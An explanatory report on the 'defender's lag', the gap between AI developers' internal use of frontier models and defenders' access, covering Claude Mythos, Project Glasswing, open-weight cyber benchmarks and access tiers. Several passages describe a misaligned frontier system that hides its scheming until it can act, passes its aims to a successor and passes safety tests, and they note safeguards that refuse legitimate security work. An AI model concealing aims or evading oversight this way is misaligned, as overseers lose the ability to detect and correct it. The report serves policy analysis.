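# How far defenders' AI tools lag behind the most capable frontier system

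## What does it mean for defenders to lag behind the frontier, and why does it matter?

AI developers usually use a new model inside their own company before anyone else can. Meanwhile, defenders often work with something older, weaker or more restricted. A *defender* is anyone who uses AI to detect, prevent or limit harm, which may come from the new model itself or from criminals using their own models. The *defender's lag* is the time between a model's first use inside its developer and when a given defender starts using it for a defensive task. The *frontier system* is the most capable AI system in existence at a given time, released or not.

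Anthropic's Claude Mythos model is one example. The company began using a first version internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post critical of what followed. On 7 April, Anthropic published a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, but did not intend to release the model to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company had concluded that the model was too good at attacking computer systems for a broad release. Instead, it gave access to selected technology partners under the name Project Glasswing, so that defenders could get ahead before equally capable models spread. The public still had no access in late June, so for four months Anthropic's staff could use the model while a hospital's network administrator outside the partner programme could not use it to look for holes in the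 hospital's own systems.

Defenders fall into roughly three groups. *Overseers* check an AI system or its developer. They include a company's safety staff, outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and regulators. They use AI to search records of another model's behaviour, write tests for it and speed up safety research. Security teams use AI to find weaknesses in software and patch them before intruders can exploit them. The wider public uses AI for less specialised tasks, such as checking claims, following what developers do and organising a response. Opinions differ on how much the public's access matters. *Model access for third-parties*, another post from 2026, argues for giving the newest models to a long list of research groups, auditors and cyber-defence projects, and treats access for the general public as a separate problem. *Beware delaying public deployment* counts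 the public's own experience of a model among the main benefits of release, because it shows people what AI can do and gives many of them access to the capability.

### Internal deployment

The lag begins with *internal deployment*, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be released. Researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers in an AI company, so a model that can do part of their work may earn the company more if it is used internally than if it is sold. A company also has little reason to sell competitors the tool that helped it reach a certain level of capability if it believes the first to reach that level will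 take the whole market. In 2025 there was little public evidence of long internal use, though Stix and colleagues cited GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff had for six months before its release.

A model inside the company may also differ from the version that customers later receive. Researchers commonly work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal model may have large amounts of computing power and permission to change the company's code, perhaps including the code that trains its successor or monitors its own behaviour. Stix and colleagues call much of this speculative, because outsiders knew little about internal practice when they wrote. Their argument about incentives is stronger. A company works on a product's safety because customers and reporters will see it fail, and it has less of that motive for a tool that only its staff will use.

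METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contrasted them with ordinary products in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A drug on a laboratory shelf harms nobody outside the laboratory, so it makes sense to test it before sale. But thieves can steal a powerful model before its release, and employees can misuse it. Regulators have been slow to account for these risks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that American and European rules as of 2025 dealt mainly with systems that companies offer to outside users, and that ambiguity about the rules' scope could let internal systems escape oversight.

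### The argument from gradual progress

One hopeful line of thought about advanced AI assumes that defenders will never be far behind. It runs as follows.

1. AI improves gradually. Before anyone builds an extremely capable system, someone builds a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse system is already very useful, and people put it to work, for defence among other things.
3. Each new system therefore meets a world that already has AI almost as capable as itself.
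4. How much damage the new system can do depends on its margin over AI-equipped defenders. Its absolute ability, compared with that of unaided people, is a poor guide.

*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the best-known statement of the gradual picture. He argued against the expectation that a single project would leap from unremarkable AI to overwhelming AI. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will normally build it earlier, and he thought an AI slightly short of "incredibly intelligent" would already bring nearly the same economic growth and military power. As a test of his view, he predicted that the world economy will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The usual label for this view, "slow takeoff", misleads many readers. Christiano expected AI to transform the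 world earlier than his opponents did, because he thought the weaker systems would matter too.

Holden Karnofsky added the argument about defence in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). He divided AI developers and governments into cautious and incautious, and hoped that at any given time the cautious ones together could contain the rest. He argued that they need powerful AI to do this, because if they abstain from building it, the incautious ones end up better armed. Among other things, he recommended "defensive deployment", which means holding a system back until there is good reason to think it safe, then deploying it urgently. He reasoned that if many people use AI to find and patch security holes, a dangerous AI of similar power will find fewer to exploit.

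That sentence depends on the words "many people use" and "of similar power", and a lag could make both untrue. Gradual progress guarantees at most that a slightly weaker system exists, not that an outside evaluator or a hospital's security team can use it. Progress inside a company could be perfectly smooth, with each model a small step beyond the previous one, while everyone outside sees nothing for a year and then faces all the steps at once. A lag therefore threatens the second premise in the list, that people put the nearly-as-good system to work for defence.

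The argument allows defenders to lag behind the frontier, but only *slightly*. How much lag is tolerable depends on an older dispute about whether small gains in ability have small effects. Critics of the gradual picture point out that chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of the human brain but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. They also argue that a modest gain in ability might abruptly change an AI's conduct, because an AI that can conceal almost all of its scheming has reason to wait until it can conceal all of it, and then to act. Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological usefulness. Developers do optimise AI for usefulness, and he expects a quantity that people deliberately optimise to grow more smoothly. If he is right, a defender a few months behind keeps most of the frontier's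 usefulness, so long as those months contain only ordinary progress. If the critics are right, even a lag of weeks could include a small gain in ability that has a large effect.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano named a related idea about what happens after a dangerous system exists, borrowing from game theory. In some two-player games, an extra move can never hurt, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. Applied to AI, the assumption is that people with well-behaved AI and comparable resources could do as well as a *misaligned* system (one with aims its developers did not intend) at gaining influence over the long-run future. A misaligned system that starts with one per cent of the world's resources should then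 end with about one per cent of the influence.

Commenters on the essay doubted that people could copy every strategy, because an AI that defers to its users may have to pass up plans too complicated for them to judge, while a misaligned AI would not. Christiano replied that he had in mind an AI guided by what its users would want on reflection, which could gather resources whose value they did not yet see. On either view, defenders still need comparable tools. Copying also takes time, and how much the delay matters depends on how fast influence compounds. Over a four-month head start, an actor's resources grow by a factor of about 1.26 if they double every year, and by a factor of 16 if they double every month.

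### Delay, capability gap and restrictions

"Six months behind" and "much less capable" are different claims, and either can be true without the other.

A defender's lag has two parts. The *release lag* runs from a model's first internal deployment until the defender is allowed to use it. The *adoption delay* runs from then until the defender is using the model for a defensive task, and includes any purchasing, security review and rebuilding of tools. Both parts vary by defender. For example, a Glasswing partner and a town council have different release lags for the same model.

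The *capability gap* is the difference between what the frontier system and the defender's tool can do at the same moment. Two common measures of capability are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's *time horizon*. The ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The gap between two models is then the difference in points, or the number of months since the frontier passed the weaker model's score. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

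A defender who always uses the newest model available to them has some lag L behind the frontier system, whose capability at time t is F(t). If every frontier model eventually reaches that defender, the capability gap is F(t) − F(t − L), or roughly the speed of progress multiplied by the lag. A four-month lag leaves a gap of four points if progress is one index point a month, and twelve points if it is three. AI that does AI research may raise that speed, and the *progress multiplier* is how many times faster capability advances with such help than without it. A commenter in the discussion *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* doubted that internal-only periods had been growing at all, but still warned that the capability gap between internal and public models could widen a great deal even if the delay in months stayed the same.

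A lag can shrink in time even as it grows in distance. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which deals with rival AI projects, gives the example of a leader who makes 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes 90% from public discoveries, which help both the leader and its rival equally. As public discoveries speed up, the leader's advantage grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in clock time. A defender who rents a model does not get the same benefit. A trailing project can use public discoveries in its own development, but the renter has to wait for the developer's decision, and faster progress does not in itself make that decision come sooner.

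*Safeguards*, which are trained refusals and separate filters that block certain requests, can also stop a security tester from getting attack code, even when the target is the tester's own network. If the insider's copy lacks the filters, the gap in practice is larger than a comparison of the two models would suggest. *Model access for third-parties* forecasts that safeguards will not add much to the gap, but some researchers who replied to it reported that cybersecurity filters were already obstructing their work. The replies also distinguish access to *study* a model from access to *use* it. An evaluator who may probe a new model for dangerous behaviour but must write the tests and read the results with last year's model has only the first kind of access, and so still lags behind the frontier.

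### Two kinds of opponent

Whether a delay hurts defenders depends on whom they face, and most human attackers lag too. A criminal group buys the same subscription as everybody else or downloads an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can run on their own machines. If attackers have a lag L(A) and defenders a lag L(D), the defenders' advantage in tools is F(t − L(D)) − F(t − L(A)), which is positive whenever defenders get the model first. *Trusted access* schemes try to create this advantage by giving vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public cannot have. Project Glasswing began six weeks after the first internal use of Mythos. By late June, its partners had a head start of about eleven weeks on anyone who depended on public release, minus the time they needed to put the model to work. Defenders outside the scheme had the same lag as the attackers,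 so they gained from the delay only through the extra time and the partners' repairs to widely used software.

Holding a model back from the market does not stop a thief from copying it or an employee from abusing it, which is why METR treats possession itself as a risk.

A misaligned frontier system has no lag at all, since it *is* the frontier, and the same goes for a small group of people who control it. With L(A) at zero, the defenders' advantage becomes F(t − L(D)) − F(t), which is negative for any delay and falls further as the delay grows. The dates of the Mythos case now read differently. The partners' six weeks are a deficit, and the four months that kept the model from criminals also kept it from everyone outside the programme who might have had to notice or resist something going wrong inside the company. (Nothing in the case suggests that Mythos was such an opponent. In *Beware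 delaying public deployment* the judgement is that it posed no significant risk of global catastrophe.)

The same post explains why checking a model at release may be too late. On its account, the decisive event is internal deployment, when a company uses its newest model to help build the next. If that model has its own aims, or serves a few people at everyone else's expense, it can pass those aims on to a successor strong enough to act on them. The successor may then be able to look safe in tests or outmanoeuvre anyone who wants to keep it off the market. Stix and colleagues focus on two similar dangers in their report: a model that covertly pursues its own goals while automating the company's research, and a company that accumulates power unseen until it can disrupt democratic institutions.

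Even a company's own safety staff, who have access to its newest model, can face this problem. If they suspect that the model is unsafe, they have reason to doubt its monitoring of its own copies. And if the danger comes from the company's leadership, the safety staff work for the people they would have to stop.

Early release also has drawbacks. Rivals can use a public model for their research or train their own models on its output, which speeds up the whole field; *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that this may be the largest drawback. On misuse by humans, it judges that delay probably helps in the near term, has an unclear effect over one to five years, and is likely to hurt in the long run. In biology, developers can block dangerous requests without hindering defenders much, whereas in computer security, defence probably has better odds against attack. Developers could also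 keep public models permanently well behind, so that vetted defenders always have a large advantage over criminals. That would take unusual discipline and forgo a great deal of revenue, and if a much stronger model did reach the public, society would be unprepared.

The post tentatively recommends that a company delay public release only if it also delays development and internal use. This does not lengthen the release lag, because the lag is measured from when the company's own staff begin to use the model.

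## How far behind are the models that defenders use?

AI companies announce when customers can use a model, but seldom when their own staff started using it. Claude Mythos Preview is an exception. For most models, outsiders have to infer the start of the release lag from another event, such as the end of a training run, a leak, or a result the company published before releasing the model. The intervals below therefore start from different events, and only those for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview start near the first internal use.

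### Release intervals by model

| Model | Interval starts from | Interval ends with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, or first internal availability, in 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months, or 6 |
| o1 | First reports of "Q*", November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | Gold-medal-level result, summer 2025 | No clear release date | Unknown; expected in August 2025 to last "months" |
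| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Limited release to partners, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Public release of Fable 5, a model of the same class, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Work on open mathematics problems, date unknown | Staged release from 3 September 2026 | Unknown |
| OpenAI's model behind the 2026 mathematics manuscripts | Announcement of a first result, September 2026 | Not public on 29 November 2026 | At least 2 months |

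GPT-4 has two figures because the delay before its release can be counted from two starting points. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders from the safety research group Redwood Research, puts the end of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) about seven months before release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI's system card gives six months of internal availability.

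The figure for o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, is less certain. It covers the time from the first reports of a project called Q* to the model's release, and Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept o1 secret throughout. But a rumour about a research project does not show that staff already had a usable model, so the true release lag may have been well under ten months.

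In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 but kept back another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expected that model to stay inside the company for months. A defender who adopted GPT-5 on launch day was therefore already behind the frontier, at least in mathematics. This lag may never have a clear end date, because a company can use what it learned from a research model in a later product without releasing the model itself.

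How long the public waited for Mythos depends on what counts as a release. The earlier figure of four months was for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected partners. If Fable 5 is an adequate substitute, the public waited three and a half months, and the Glasswing partners had a nine-week head start. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used similar dates. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, he wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

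The 42 days to the partners' release may also overstate how long the company had those abilities internally. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal checkpoint, a copy saved before the model was finished, from the much stronger version that partners received in April. If staff began in February with something like the early checkpoint, the company had the stronger version for less than 42 days before partners received it.

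GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September, but the date when people first used it is unknown. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so somebody was using it before the launch. OpenAI did not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said in late September that it had held that version back because of how it behaved, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

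OpenAI has not released the last model in the table. In September 2026 the company said that an unreleased model had worked for about 88 hours and produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, which *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributed to an "internal frontier model". The model was still not public on 29 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The two-month gap is a minimum because it counts only from when OpenAI announced a result.

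According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*, Anthropic also said that it had used "unreleased Claude models" to find weaknesses in lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods. It published four papers on the findings and said they had no practical consequences for today's security systems. Outside cryptographers reviewed the findings, but the public could not yet use the models to look for more weaknesses.

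### What inside information is worth

A defender who cannot use the newest model may still know a good deal about it. Buck Shlegeris, who drafted the Redwood post, estimated that learning the private information that comes with a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would be as useful for making AI go well as learning now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. He says this is close to the median view among the company staff he had asked.

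He reached it by judging what insiders know in three areas. He gave the most weight to safety work: how companies train a model's character, which alignment problems come up, how staff deal with them, and how they prevent misuse. He ranked early knowledge of a model's capabilities second, though he thinks insiders now gain little from it because companies tend to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. He ranked secret algorithms and architectures last. Some had mattered. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before Google DeepMind published them. But he expects few such secrets to bear on safety, and open-weight models already reveal much about how companies train models.

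This is Shlegeris's considered guess about his own position, and he says he is not very sure of it. He often talks to company researchers and hears rumours, so a regulator or a hospital's security team would presumably learn more from a job inside an AI company than he would. He reckons that working there as a technical employee would close more than half, though not all, of the information gap between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive.

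The estimate covers only information. Buck and Anders deliberately leave out the advantage of using the newest models for research, which is the main concern for a defender who needs a tool. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test results on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, but the public waited nine more weeks for a comparable model. During those weeks, an administrator who read that a model could write working attacks had a reason to hurry, but still had to look for vulnerabilities with an older model.

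### Have the intervals grown or shrunk?

The delays before public release seem to have shrunk between 2023 and the spring of 2026. GPT-4 spent about half a year inside OpenAI, and o1 perhaps longer, while a Mythos-class model reached the public in three and a half months even though Anthropic considered the first version too dangerous for general release. Buck and Anders attributed the change to competition, since OpenAI's lead had narrowed so much that it probably could not hold back a leading model for seven months again. They expected the delays to keep shrinking for a while and to lengthen only if one company pulled well ahead.

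In the autumn of 2026, however, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and kept its mathematics model internal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches describes this more narrowly, as a hold on some newer models until filters against misuse improve, and notes that Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. On either account, some finished models now have a release lag with no announced end.

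Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors, with an exemption for alignment, security and safety work. For those two weeks, the company's safety staff would have a newer tool than the colleagues who build the next model. This would not shorten the release lag for outside defenders, which has already begun by the time the safety staff are using the model.

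There is too little data to establish a firm trend, and the missing data probably makes the intervals look shorter than they are. An average over released models leaves out models still inside the company, for which only the wait so far is known, and models that never come out, which have no final figure. Outsiders also tend to hear of an unreleased model when the company has a result to show, so a long period of unannounced internal use might leave no public trace. Pistillo found signs in the system cards for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that staff had used each model before release, but the passages he quotes don't say for how long.

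The frequency of launches does not show how long a company's staff use a model before its release. A company that releases a model every two months could have used each one internally for a week or for half a year. These intervals probably shortened up to the spring of 2026 and have begun to lengthen at the two companies with the best-documented cases, though the evidence for the lengthening comes from a single autumn.

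### How far open-weight models trail

Some defenders use open-weight models instead of renting closed ones. They may be unable to send their data to another company, or may want a tool that no provider can alter or withdraw. They have to wait for an open developer to match what closed developers have already released.

The usual way to measure this wait is to count the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On the day their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days. After release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December,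 when it still led the open-weight models.

Other general estimates are similar. Epoch AI's for 2026 is about four months, and Mozilla's, from September, is three to six. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports the Mozilla figure and suggests that Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, could fall nine months behind because of tighter American rules on renting chips and closed developers' efforts to stop *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the output of someone else's. Nine months is a forecast, and no one has yet measured a gap that large on a general index. Outsiders can't distil a model that its developer hasn't released, so a longer release lag may also slow the open models that follow.

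For computer security, the most careful measurement comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute used two kinds of test and found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a web application or reverse-engineering a program. The easiest were suited to a technical person with little security experience, while the eight hardest required ten years or more of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed as well as Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

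In the second kind of test, the model had to attack a simulated network from start to finish without help. The network that AISI describes in detail has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber capability even when it was new.

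The upper figure of seven months comes from the simulated networks. AISI gives these less weight because it had fewer of them than short tasks, and because when a model stalls, it is hard to tell whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. The networks also have no human defenders. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

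In 2025 the same institute had measured a gap of six to ten months, so open models appeared to be catching up. AISI cautions that this result covers only cyber capabilities and does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A newer figure from Epoch AI gives some reason for that caution. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Barry used a different index, so the two results do not show that the gap has widened, but they give no sign that it is still closing.

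All these figures start from the closed model's *public* release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The full distance from the frontier system also includes the release lag. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, matched Fable 5's score on 3 December, 177 days after Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's staff had begun using a Mythos model 105 days before Fable 5's release, which brings the total to 282 days, or a little over nine months. This is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate, because the model that staff had in February may have scored lower than Fable 5.

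The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models can help some defenders. AISI treats it as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can repair their systems before anyone can download the same capabilities without safeguards. Defenders who rely on open weights don't get this time, because attackers get the same model on the same day.

### From months to capability

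At a constant rate of progress, a lag in months can be converted into a capability gap. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 1.25 points a month, a lag of L months leaves a gap of 1.25 × L points. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the frontier system can handle tasks 2^(L/4) times as long as the defender's tool can, at the same success rate. The last column below applies this multiplier to a defender whose tool has a 50% time horizon of four hours.

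| Lag | Gap in ECI points | Ratio of task lengths | Frontier system's task length if the defender's is 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | about 3 | 1.5 | about 6 hours |
| 4 months | 5 | 2 | 8 hours |
| 7 months | nearly 9 | 3.4 | about 13 hours |

Epoch AI's general figure for open-weight models is four months, and AISI's range for cyber tasks goes up to seven. The 2.5-month figure is Shlegeris's estimate of a lag in information, so it does not imply that outsiders' tools are three points weaker. The 2.5-month row shows what a lag in model access of that length would mean.

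These conversions are rough. They assume that capability rises smoothly, and the ratio of task lengths depends heavily on the doubling time. With the doubling time of about seven months that Delaney and Acharya still quoted in 2025, a seven-month lag means tasks twice as long instead of 3.4 times as long. The measures also leave out much of what a defender cares about. Two models with the same index score can differ widely on any one task, because the index blends many benchmarks. A time horizon at 50% success is the task length at which a tool fails half the time. A tool that fails that often may be fine for generating leads but useless for responding automatically to an intrusion.

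For computer security, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a separate index, the Cyber-ECI, and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The line doesn't reach that score until around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

A defender outside Project Glasswing whose best tool on 7 April was exactly on the trend line was therefore about seven months of ordinary progress behind, even if that tool had come out that morning. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos for only 42 days by then, so at a constant rate of progress the gap would have been 42 days of improvement. The actual gap was about five times as large. Averages taken over a year or more smooth out such jumps, but defenders have to face them on the day they happen.

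The jump was also uneven across tasks. Most of the benchmarks in the index test whether a model can write an *exploit*, meaning code or input that takes advantage of a known weakness. Epoch AI found a clear leap in writing exploits, but could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at discovering weaknesses. Twenty-one organisations reported far more serious vulnerabilities in April and May 2026 than in 2025, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. Only one benchmark in the index, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence. It tests whether a model can read threat reports and write rules to detect intrusions. The seven-month figure therefore mostly measures how far Mythos Preview had advanced at attack, and the gap could be quite different for a defender who writes detection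 rules.

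## Who gets the newest system first, and who decides?

Defenders get the same model at different times because someone decides the order of access. Until June 2026, the developer usually decided alone. Since then, the US government has helped decide who may use some of the most capable models, and one of its letters led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers worldwide.

### Why developers hold models back

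Testing a new model takes time, and the results can delay its release further. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it feared misuse. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. People who want to fix such a flaw start with the same request to the model as people who want to exploit it. Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it offered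 models of this class to everyone.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company still knew of no developer with safeguards that were both strong and precise enough. Anthropic nevertheless released Fable 5 a week later, probably with safeguards that were strong enough but not precise enough. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, described the launch as deliberately conservative and accepted that the model would refuse some legitimate security work.

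Vetting customers can guard against misuse, but it does not help when the problem is the model's own behaviour, as it was with GPT-6.1 Astra. Even a trustworthy customer cannot guarantee how the model will behave.

Developers also worry that rivals will use a new model's answers to train their own. This fear cannot fully explain who got Mythos Preview first, because the first group included Google, a direct competitor.

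Computing power is scarce, so a developer may ration a model even among people it trusts. After an initial period covered by free credits, Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing's members $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. Under the current terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a vetted individual on the cheapest paid plan can use Mythos only by buying extra credits. On the more expensive individual plans, Mythos and Fable together can use up to half of the weekly allowance, after which the user must also buy credits. These limits slow down people who already have access, but they don't show that a shortage of computing power kept anyone else out.

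Commercial secrecy can limit access to knowledge as well as to models. Glasswing's members at first worked under confidentiality terms that limited what they could share. Anthropic later let them share findings and good practice with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*, citing a Wall Street Journal report.

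Who gets early access depends on which of these motives a company has. A company that fears misuse can let trustworthy defenders in early. One that fears copying has reason to exclude other AI developers, however good their security teams are. If the model misbehaves, the company has reason to keep it from its own staff as well.

### The case for giving defenders a head start

*Differential access* is the policy of giving defenders powerful AI for computer security before attackers can get it, and helping them use it. Its supporters expect such abilities to spread whatever the first developer does. Attackers can wait for an open-weight model or steal a closed one, and a well-funded intelligence service can build its own. If the developer withholds its model from everyone, defenders will have fixed nothing with it by the time attackers catch up, while releasing it to everyone at once lets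 attackers start on the same day as defenders. Giving defenders access first gives them time to find and fix flaws, which later attackers then can't exploit even with more capable models.

A developer should control access more tightly when a tool is more dangerous. It can promote a low-risk tool to everyone, offer a riskier one to a wide group of vetted users, and limit the most dangerous to a few selected users. The developer also has to consider how many people depend on each defender, and how well that defender can use and protect the tool. These considerations often conflict. Many people depend on a rural hospital, for example, but it may have nobody who can run an AI that writes attacks or keep attackers from getting it. The developer can still help the hospital indirectly by giving the model to the companies that write its software or to specialists who test its systems.

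Anthropic defended Glasswing in similar terms. In a statement that Fortune (2026) quoted at the launch, the company said it expected these capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. In June, it predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

The early end of that range looks plausible because the open-weight Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5's general score on 3 December, though that score is weak evidence of hacking skill.

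The case for a head start depends on defenders using the time well, and on their repairs reaching people outside the scheme. It also depends on the opponent being an outside attacker who does not yet have the model, rather than the frontier system itself.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also opened Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Tech Brew lists the Pentagon among the early members. Participants could use the system to search their own code and open-source code for weaknesses, test programs without seeing the source code, and simulate attacks on their systems.

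Anthropic said at the launch on 7 April that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The 42 days between first internal use and launch therefore overstate the release lag for the most favoured defenders, who may have waited only two or three weeks.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company chose organisations whose code was so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is the most selective form of differential access, but a fix from one widely used supplier can protect thousands of organisations that never use the model, provided they install the fix.

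Many more wanted to join, and Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the roughly 200 members in June were 0.1 per cent of that number. Anthropic listed maintainers of critical open-source software and "safety testers" for later expansion, so two months after the launch it still regarded both groups as underserved.

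In August, Anthropic began offering results from Claude Mythos 5 to people who could not use the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user who can talk to a model can try to steer it towards an attack, but has much less scope to do so if they receive only a list of suggested patches. Business customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning product, could now have Mythos 5 search code they owned. For each flaw, the product reported the type, the severity and its confidence in the finding, and proposed a repair that a person had to approve. Anthropic was also working with security companies to run Mythos 5 inside their products. A hospital that buys such a product benefits from a newer model than its staff can use themselves, but only for tasks the vendor has anticipated.

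### Anthropic's present tiers

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. The combined programme has three tiers, which all include Mythos models but differ in which requests the safeguards still block.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it allows | User limit | Target for a decision |
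|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, checking whether a suspected flaw is real | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Also authorised attacks on systems, and writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Also authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | 25 | None |

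Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with the safeguards for two of the tiers. The model tried each of ten challenges five times, and each challenge required it to plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages. For an ordinary customer, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34. Only the user's permissions differed across the three sets of attempts. The challenges resemble attacks, however, so the results don't show how often the Defense Access safeguards interfere with analysing an intrusion or repairing code.

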